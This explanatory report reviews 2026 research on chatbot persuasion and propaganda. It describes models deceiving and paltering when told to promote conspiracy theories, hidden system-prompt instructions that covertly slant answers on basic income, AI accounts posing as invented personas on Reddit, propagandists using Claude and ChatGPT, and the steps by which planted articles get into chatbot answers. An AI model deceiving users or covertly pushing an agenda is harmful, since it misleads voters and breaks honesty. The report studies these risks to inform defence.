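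A chatbot can also lead people to a false conclusion with mostly true claims. When GPT-4o had no instruction to be accurate, it raised belief in the theories by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. A woman might wonder, for example, whether aircraft are spraying chemicals on her town. A chatbot can truthfully tell her that governments have paid for cloud seeding, that some military tests were secret for years, and that officials have lied about them. If it leaves out that the trails she sees are condensation, these true claims may make her more convinced that the spraying is real.

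A chatbot can mislead someone using only true statements, which psychologists call paltering. A fact-checker who examines each claim separately will find nothing to correct, so a rule against false statements can't fully protect people from being misled.

### Can people tell a bad argument from a good one?

Hugo Mercier, one of the sceptics who argue that demand limits misinformation, has long said that people are less gullible than they seem and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. If he is right, true conclusions should have an advantage, because there is more good evidence for them.

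The participants' ratings show little of this resistance. In the two experiments where GPT-4o was free to lie, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than the arguments against it. With the safeguards removed, the scores were 4.1 and 3.8 out of 5. People also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative, less adversarial and about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot promoted the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it.

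People may have preferred the misleading chatbot partly because they had chosen theories they already found somewhat plausible, which the debunking chatbot had to contradict. This preference may not be general. When the researchers pooled conversations across all four experiments, counting only those in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, they reported higher overall ratings for debunking. They don't reconcile this with their earlier results or with their conclusion that people preferred the misleading chatbot. The ratings do support the claim that a chatbot can mislead people without losing their trust.

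Mercier could still be right about how people reason. A careful reader can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from a laboratory report, but he would have to look the report up to learn that it doesn't exist, and the typical conversation in the GPT-4o experiments lasted less than six minutes. A conversational style may also make him less likely to check. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people put more trust in chatbots that were more conversational, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong".

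Experience with AI may offer some protection, since frequent users were harder to sway in either direction. People who said they trusted AI were easier to sway. Political views made no reliable difference.

### Corrections and sharing

Everyone who had heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory then learned that it might have lied. They then talked with a second chatbot, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With standard GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

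People who had just accepted a falsehood were willing to give it up when corrected. But few people misled outside an experiment will get a correction within minutes from someone who knows exactly what they heard. The experiments also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because ethics required correcting everyone. If those beliefs lasted as well as the effect of debunking did in 2024, a late correction would have much more to undo.

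The truth had its clearest advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In the experiment with the four newer models, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it, though nothing was published. After debunking, the share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share who would post in support rose by only about 9 points, and when Gemini did, it rose by 4. None of these three increases was statistically clear.

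In conversations where the model argued its assigned side, debunking had about three times as much effect on participants' posts as promotion did. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when their reputation is at stake. A woman may half believe that a vaccine contains a tracking device and still not want her colleagues to know. If they are right, false beliefs would spread from person to person more slowly than the effects on private opinion suggest. But she can still decline the vaccine without telling anyone, so debunking's larger effect on posts offers less protection against private decisions.

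### Instructions to be accurate and models that refuse

Telling GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. In 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory. It often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it was about 64% as effective as standard GPT-4o.

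Debunking remained about as effective as before, so honesty did little to reduce the chatbot's persuasiveness when it argued for a true conclusion. That fits the finding in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that 95.7% of a persuasive chatbot's claims scored above the accuracy threshold. However, many of the most persuasive chatbots in the Science study were less accurate.

Whoever writes the system prompt can leave the instruction out, so this safeguard would help an honest company avoid misleading people by accident but wouldn't stop a propagandist. The researchers offer it only as a proof of concept.

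GPT-5.2's results are more encouraging because its resistance came from OpenAI's own safeguards. It had the same instructions as the other models, including permission to invent evidence, but it argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it and openly refused in another 15.6%. On average, belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear the case for it. Only 3.6% of the model's claims in these conversations were false. The paper's abstract says the model refused "almost entirely", which slightly overstates the result, since it still tried to promote the theory about one time in five.

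The result shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but not that newer models generally will. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were much newer than GPT-4o, yet they produced a larger share of falsehoods and raised belief more. The four companies have since released newer models, which need to be tested separately.

Those tests should also include long conversations. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a study of seven models in which the user kept insisting on the same false statement. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed the statement, and some models wavered. The study measured how well models resisted pressure from a mistaken user, not how they responded to a hidden instruction to deceive, but it also found large differences between models.

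### Questions without a correct answer

Fact-checkers can't settle policy questions such as whether the government should pay for college, so researchers need another way to tell good influence from bad on these questions. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing chatbots with deliberative polls. Organisers of these polls bring together a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, and let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. They survey everyone before and after. The change in opinion is an estimate of how the public's views would shift if people had the time and information to consider the matter properly.

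The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, clean energy and the design of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models for about ten minutes. The chatbots had no side to argue for. Most participants discussed one of the poll topics, while a control group talked about travel.

Opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. This happened on both the political questions and those about chatbots, but not in the control group. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had similar effects, although participants enjoyed some much more than others.

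The chatbots didn't reproduce one benefit of deliberation. The polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the chatbots left it about the same. The researchers suspect this is because of sycophancy, though they didn't test it. A chatbot may drift toward the user's view, while a person who disagrees will probably go on disagreeing.

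These results concern chatbots acting as discussion partners, so they are evidence about ordinary use rather than propaganda. The match with the polls is an average across many proposals, so a chatbot could still push people the wrong way on some. Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to train models to match the polls, because a chatbot could move people in the same direction as deliberation without giving them good reasons to change their minds.

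## Whether chatbots persuade people in everyday use

Velez and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it quietly takes a side.

### The field experiment

In the summer of 2026, researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled in the researchers' chatbot service. It offered web search, voice and file uploads, much like a commercial product. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, the service had no instructions about universal basic income, and people got used to it by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

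On 4 August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of basic income. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

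The chatbot's hidden instruction was to wait until a conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty, and then add one or two sentences for or against basic income. The chatbot was to do this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. A supporter of basic income who asked how to budget after losing his job might get several paragraphs about budgeting and a sentence about what the policy would cost.

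Velez and colleagues picked basic income to give the chatbot a good chance of persuading people. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to many everyday questions. An AI company might also want to promote it, since a non-profit chaired by Sam Altman has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

After eight weeks, the stealth persuasion had moved attitudes toward the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. This effect is only just distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.000 to 0.069). The single overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers detected no effect of stealth persuasion in any of the weekly surveys and no sign that one was building up. On the question they treated as a yes-or-no ballot, stealth persuasion gained 1 percentage point (−1.6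 to 3.7), compared with 21 for the overt conversation.

### Why stealth persuasion did so little

Many people in the stealth group never came across the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of their conversations, and after five weeks only a third of them had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks. Some of the mentions didn't clearly argue the assigned side. Over eight weeks, the average person in the group had only 1.2 conversations that did.

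Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only people who had such a conversation, its average effect on the whole group is 0.51 times its effect on the people it reached. Velez and colleagues used this relationship to estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on those reached, which corresponds to about 0.034 across the whole group, allowing for rounding.

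If the argument had reached everyone and worked equally well on them, the effect would have doubled to 0.068, still less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The argument's limited reach therefore explains a factor of about two in the difference, and the remaining factor of about five must have another explanation.

Part of the reason is probably that a passing remark is a weak argument. The sentences that named basic income typically totaled 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. The overt chatbot could also answer objections, while someone who wanted help with a budget had little reason to raise any. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that chatbots persuade best in long conversations full of information.

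Timing also mattered, because people in the overt group answered the questions immediately after their conversation, while many in the stealth group had seen the argument days or weeks earlier. About a quarter of those who completed the final survey had had a conversation in the previous 24 hours that gave the chatbot a chance to make its argument. Among them, the estimated effect on those the argument reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the overt effect. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and people who discussed money that day may differ from the rest, but the result is consistent with other studies in which the effect faded quickly.

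The models themselves were able to persuade people. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, a single conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

Repetition did not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive either. The third of users whose earlier chats suggested the most openings for persuasion had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest openings, but their views moved no further. That difference is too small to show much about the effect of a chatbot that makes the same argument every day.

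A hidden slant changed opinions more when people were discussing the subject. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers secretly instructed users' chatbots either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was too small to detect.

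| Type of persuasion | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| One overt conversation about basic income | 0.36 |
| Paid discussion of social media with a secretly slanted chatbot | 0.17 |
| Stealth, people reached who had given an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Stealth, all people reached | 0.068 |
| Stealth, everyone in the group | 0.034 |

The social media test was on another topic, and the researchers had not registered it in advance. But of these tests, it most resembles a voter asking a slanted chatbot about a ballot measure, because the conversation is about the subject and the user doesn't know the chatbot is slanted. The main experiment is reassuring about chatbots that have to bring up politics themselves, but less so about chatbots answering political questions.

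### What users noticed

Even with this restrained instruction, people in the stealth group were more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case. These differences are small and only just statistically significant, and the stealth group used and trusted the service about as much as everyone else did. But the instruction reduced their willingness to keep using the chatbot about three times as much as it changed their views on basic income.

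A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot argue more openly, and people easily notice when a chatbot does that. When participants rated whether a chatbot was trying to persuade them, they rated the one that argued openly 1.55 standard deviations higher than one that discussed autumn.

Grok's remarks about "white genocide" in May 2025 are an extreme case, and the public noticed them almost at once. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, a much cruder version of the kind of change Velez and colleagues made. The episode doesn't show whether Grok convinced anyone. It also doesn't show that secret persuasion generally gets caught, because a subtler attempt that succeeded would go unnoticed.

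### Limits in both directions

Velez and colleagues think several features of their experiment made stealth persuasion easier than it would be for a company. They chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, paid people to use the chatbot, and put economic topics on its home page. They expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The researchers changed only the system prompt, while a company could also train its model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks when the persuasion began, and they knew the study might show them persuasive material. Because the first effect was so small, the researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later, so they can't say whether the effect lasted.

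The choice of a single issue could have mattered in either direction. A company that favoured one party on every subject, from rent to hospital waiting times, would give its chatbot many more chances to persuade users, but it would also give outside testers many more chances to find the bias.

The experiment couldn't detect whether an agreeable chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean, because its chatbot always argued against the user's view. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University quoted in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), worries that voters will "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". That could make people more extreme without changing which side they are on.

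### The secret test on Reddit

People on the Reddit forum used in the University of Zurich's secret test invite others to change their minds, so getting their attention wasn't a problem. The AI accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of human users. Besides the supposed rape victim, the invented characters Linch lists included a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers scrapped the study after a public backlash.

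Linch argues that the deception makes the test more realistic, since anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would probably lie too. That is a good reason to take the test seriously as evidence about propagandists, but it measures persuasion less well than the field experiment does. Its score depends on people saying publicly that they had changed their minds, and it compares the AI with whichever humans chose to reply, not with a control group.

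The test suggests that AI can also persuade people outside the laboratory when they want to hear arguments. Everyone who posts on that forum has asked for arguments, so whether the result applies to chatbots depends on how often chatbot users ask for them too.

### How often people ask about politics

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last full week of September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations.

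These are a developer's own figures, but they can be roughly checked against the field experiment. On the researchers' service, 0.74% of conversations in August and September were about the midterms. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* puts a narrower category of political requests at about half a percent, based on data that Anthropic released for April and May. That ranked 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Only 3% of those conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

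Political use of chatbots looks rarer when measured as a share of conversations than as a share of people. If a man talks to a chatbot ten times a week and asks about the sheriff's race once in two months, about 1% of his conversations are political, but he has still used a chatbot to help him vote. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults from mid-October. That 8% is about 20 million people. These users most often wanted to know candidates' positions or check facts.

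Even a small share of a service's traffic can also matter politically. According to Free Systems, Facebook executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw, but this did little to settle the argument over Facebook's effect on elections.

Political use also rises as a vote approaches. In states that held primaries in May, the political share of Claude conversations rose by about 20% compared with other states. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day in November were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. About 10% touched on politics.

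This timing makes it less reassuring that persuasion fades. An argument heard in June may have lost most of its effect by November, but someone who reads a chatbot's answer in the polling station car park will vote before the effect can fade.

### What voters wanted from chatbots

Most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Anthropic found that people asking about less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or choosing.

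Reporters found the same thing among individual voters. NPR describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by the criteria he chose. Other voters told NPR they relied on chatbots for local races with little news coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude how she might vote strategically to keep a Republican out of the mayoral run-off. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member.

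That advice served a goal the voter had chosen, unlike advice from a chatbot pursuing its own agenda. But she had been torn between the two candidates, so a slanted answer could easily have decided her vote.

Velez and colleagues argue that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. This is plausible for a Senate race but less so for a judicial election. A loyal Republican who would never change her mind about Donald Trump may know nothing about either candidate for judge. People are most likely to ask a chatbot whom to vote for in contests like this, where they are least likely to have made up their minds.

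Chatbots can also mislead voters when no one is trying to persuade them. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates.

A September 2025 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more encouraging results. It found that around the 2024 general election, about 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice. In randomised experiments, people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who searched the web, and they became less likely to believe false claims. The comparison with web search is useful because many of these voters would otherwise have used a search engine. But even if chatbots inform people on average, they can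 still harm individual voters, for example by giving someone the wrong registration deadline.

The figures published since the midterms count conversations and topics. They don't show whether anyone voted differently because of a chatbot.

### Costs and close elections

Simon cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs a campaign $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by ordinary methods, including the cost of reaching people. A chatbot company would not have to pay to reach people who already use its chatbot, but trying to persuade them would risk losing customers and getting caught. Some campaigns have tried to change what existing chatbots tell voters about them, perhaps to avoid the cost of reaching those voters themselves.

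Velez and colleagues warn that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Suppose four million people vote on a state ballot measure, and a million of them use the same company's chatbot. The company secretly tells the chatbot to favour the measure whenever there is an opportunity. Half of those users already support the measure, which leaves 500,000 opponents to persuade. If the chatbot gains 1 percentage point among them, as in the field experiment, 5,000 people switch sides. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by 10,000 votes, or a quarter of a percentage point.

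Few elections are that close, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The calculation is very uncertain because the experiment's result is compatible with both no gain and a gain of 3.7 points.

The company could instead slant only its answers to people who ask about the measure. If 8% of voters get election information from chatbots and half of those use this company's, the slanted answers would reach 160,000 people, including 80,000 opponents. In the social media test, a hidden slant had about half the effect of an overt conversation. Half of the overt conversation's 21-percentage-point effect is about 10 points, so about 8,000 opponents would switch sides. That figure is probably too high for most real contests, because it comes from an issue where opinions were easy to move and it treats neutral people as opponents. Still, this method might change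 as many votes as the first one while affecting far fewer conversations. Outsiders could detect it by asking the chatbot about the measure, but they would have to do so before the vote.

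## Propaganda made with chatbots and propaganda repeated by them

Propagandists can use a chatbot to write material that they publish elsewhere, or they can publish false claims for chatbots to find.

### How propagandists have used chatbots

Most public evidence about chatbot-written propaganda comes from the chatbots' developers, who ban the accounts they catch and report publicly on some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate propaganda operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for material that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six. The scale measures how far material spread, not whether anyone believed it.

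Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations. Anthropic traced one to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake local news sites. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them. Claude sometimes rewrote the same real news story with opposite slants for different audiences. The sites' coordination became visible in September 2025, when they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Few real readers seem to have responded, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

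A Russian operation in Latin America, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, relied on a chatbot much less and spread much further. It centred on a think tank whose supposed leader, Mia Clark, didn't exist (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, 2026). The think tank hired local people who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. These employees seem to have produced much of what it published (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026).

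During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The government had to deny this publicly, so the evidence that the recording had an effect doesn't depend on the group's reports to its superiors, which it had good reason to exaggerate. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had stopped at that level.

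OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation at the same time. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) gives the example of Ervin B. Hoskins, a supposed freelancer whose warning about the war with Iran appeared in a small Florida newspaper. The operators used ChatGPT to revise their English. OpenAI put this operation in Category Four because real news outlets had published the articles, though many drew little response from readers.

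| Operation | Run by | Main use of the chatbot | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | One local operator | Writing tweets in batches of 50 | 1 |
| Fake local news sites | French advertising agency | Writing and rewriting articles | 2 |
| International Burke Institute, a dubious think tank | Operators in Russia | Writing social media posts | 3 (low end) |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Russian-speaking media coordinator | Writing scripts, posts and staff contracts | 4 |
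| Invented journalists | Operators in Iran | Revising articles in English | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Operators in Russia | Writing internal reports | 5 |

### Cheaper to produce, but no easier to spread

In these cases, operations that had a chatbot write more of their propaganda did not reach more people. The French agency published thousands of articles but had almost no audience, while the radio station already had listeners and the invented journalists reached the readers of real newspapers. Anthropic found that the operations with the widest genuine reach were those that state media distributed. The companies chose which cases to publish, so the pattern may not hold for all operations, but it fits the sceptics' view that attracting attention is harder than producing text.

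However, the ratings are low partly because of the bans. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, and nobody can know what audience they would have found.

In an independent study, *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI. Once it did, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

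Propagandists with access to a chatbot may still copy articles rather than generate them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT only to promote the site. Their posts got few views, though their Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* also describes the operation's reach as modest.

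Chatbots may help propagandists more by reducing the staff they need than by writing their propaganda. Three Iranian state institutions used Claude to write operating manuals, plan campaigns and build databases of people to target, work that Anthropic says would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) concludes that AI almost certainly improved Iran's influence operations without changing its basic strategy.

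Savings like these matter most to people who could never have afforded an office. One person in rural Bangladesh, rotating through 29 Claude accounts, ran a program that produced invented news stories in fixed batches for livestreams aimed at villagers with limited literacy. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Goldstein and colleagues expected cheap text to attract newcomers like this one. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

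Another operation used a chatbot to hold conversations, which is closer to what the persuasion experiments tested. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style, and discuss politics with his contacts, who apparently thought they were talking to him. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two, but that scale measures how far content spreads, so it is poorly suited to private conversations. Nobody has measured whether these conversations changed anyone's mind.

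In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) similarly concludes from the evidence as a whole that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, but that its effect on public opinion is still in question.

### What the developers can't see

A developer can watch a propagandist prepare a campaign on its own chatbot, but it has to rely on public sources to learn what happens after publication. It also can't see what the propagandist does with other companies' products. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that tried to use ChatGPT for some of its content and other companies' tools for its videos. Tips from outside fill some of these gaps. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after a tip from OpenAI, and the radio operation after a tip from All Eyes On Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries.

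AI companies can't ban a propagandist who runs a downloaded model on his own computers. The best-known evidence about an operation that American AI companies couldn't see comes from leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the documents suggest GoLaxy was using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Lawfare says they describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates fake personas.

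GoLaxy couldn't have used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, in the campaigns the documents cover, though an opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) connects its platform to that model. The documents concern Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The documents are also the company's description of its own system, and may exaggerate what it can do. An Istanbul firm that used Claude to build an election platform aimed at Malaysia called its product "military-grade", but Anthropic found no evidence that its roughly 1,000 fake accounts had reached real communities.

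The published cases therefore probably overrepresent operators who were careless or who preferred American chatbots. They show that propagandists use these products, but not how much propaganda AI produces in total.

### How a planted article reaches an answer

Source seeding doesn't require finding an audience, because the chatbot delivers the claim to someone who has asked a question. The usual example is the Pravda network, a group of Moscow-based websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 and aims to influence what chatbots say rather than persuade readers directly.

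An article can get into a chatbot's answers through its training:

1. The network publishes a false claim in many versions on many sites.
2. Software that gathers text for a developer copies some of those pages.
3. If the developer's filters miss them, training makes the model slightly more likely to produce the claim. Many copies have more influence than one, unless the developer removes duplicates.
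4. Months later, a user asks about the subject and the model repeats the claim, often without any sign of where it came from.

It can also arrive through web search, which is much faster:

1. A user asks about a recent event, and the chatbot searches the web.
2. If reliable outlets have written little about the event, planted pages make up much of what it finds.
3. The model summarises those pages, sometimes with a link that makes the claim look well sourced.

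Caucus AI, a company that studies what chatbots say about politics, tested how fast the second route works by adding material to Wikipedia. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reports that the material appeared in a chatbot's answer about 12 minutes later. A developer can block a bad site from search results almost as quickly, but it is harder to remove a claim that a model has learned in training. Training can also make answers more accurate. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which models' answers greatly improved once fact-checking articles were in the training data.

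NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on claims from the Pravda network in early 2025. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time, according to The Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025), and seven of the ten cited the network's articles. The citations suggest that the chatbots found many of the claims through search. A single page can be enough to get a claim repeated if nobody else has written about the subject, so the network may not have needed to publish millions of articles.

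Researchers call such a gap a data void. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes one that opened two weeks before the midterm elections. On 20 October 2026, a group linked to Russia posted a fake video accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The video had more than 850,000 views within a day. The next morning, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false accusation when asked about it. The sources that AI Overview cited didn't mention the accusation.

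The chatbots repeated a false story that the propagandists had put online before anyone had published a rebuttal. The propagandists may not have been targeting chatbots. A voter who had seen the video and tried to check it with a chatbot could have come away more convinced that it was true.

Reliable publishers can make these gaps worse by blocking AI companies from their pages, which leaves more room for propaganda sites that allow access. Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, found that far-right and very inaccurate sites had made themselves easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual outlets had, according to The New York Times.

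### Why the audits disagree

The most encouraging recent test is one that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

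The chatbots clearly debunked the false story in about three-quarters of their answers. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, examined it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta's chatbot failed this test when asked about the story that wounded Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not question the story until the sixth paragraph.

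NPR also compared how often each tool gave users nothing to challenge the falsehood. Chatbots did better than ordinary search results, even though the rules favoured search engines, which passed if at least one relevant link on the first page did not repeat the claim uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links, but they varied widely by company. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while those in Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of them.

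Other audits report anything from 18% to 90% failure:

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | Repeating a false claim | 18% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Repeating a false claim | 35% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Not clearly debunking a foreign falsehood | About 25% |
| NewsGuard, August 2026, ten Western chatbots | Not debunking a pro-China falsehood | 24% |
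| NewsGuard, August 2026, seven Chinese chatbots | Not debunking a pro-China falsehood | 53% |
| Forum AI, May 2026, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, May 2026, election questions | Inaccuracy, bias or poor choice of sources | 90% |

The two Forum AI figures in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) come from the same answers. Chatbots fail a third of the time, or nearly always if a slanted answer or a weak source counts as a failure. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found a similar gap in October 2025, when journalists judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The journalists found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers, but major problems with accuracy in only 20%.

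Refusals affect the comparison even more. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025, by which time they were searching the web for current events. If refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%, even though the share of questions on which chatbots repeated the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%.

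NewsGuard counted refusals as failures in August 2026. Lin and Blachez (2026) explain in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* that the Chinese chatbots scored worse mainly because they often declined to discuss subjects sensitive in Beijing. A refusal leaves the user uninformed but doesn't mislead her, so an audit that combines refusals with false answers hides a difference that matters in assessing disinformation.

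The wording of the questions also affects what a test measures. NewsGuard's regular audits in 2025 included requests a propagandist might make, such as asking for an article that promotes the false claim, to test whether a chatbot will help write disinformation. NPR's questions were closer to what a curious or misinformed reader might ask, so its result is a better guide to accidental exposure.

Scores also depend on the language of the question. Euronews (2025) cites a test in which the chatbot from the French company Mistral repeated false information about France 58% of the time in English but 31% in French. Mistral pointed to differences between versions with and without web search. NPR, which tested only in English, cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese.

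Chatbots have responded differently to Chinese propaganda that exaggerated how many people signed a petition in Taiwan calling for the president to step down. ChatGPT told NPR's testers that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In another test, by NewsGuard, Copilot repeated the false claim and cited a site from a network of 13 fake news outlets, while DeepSeek, answering in Mandarin, cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

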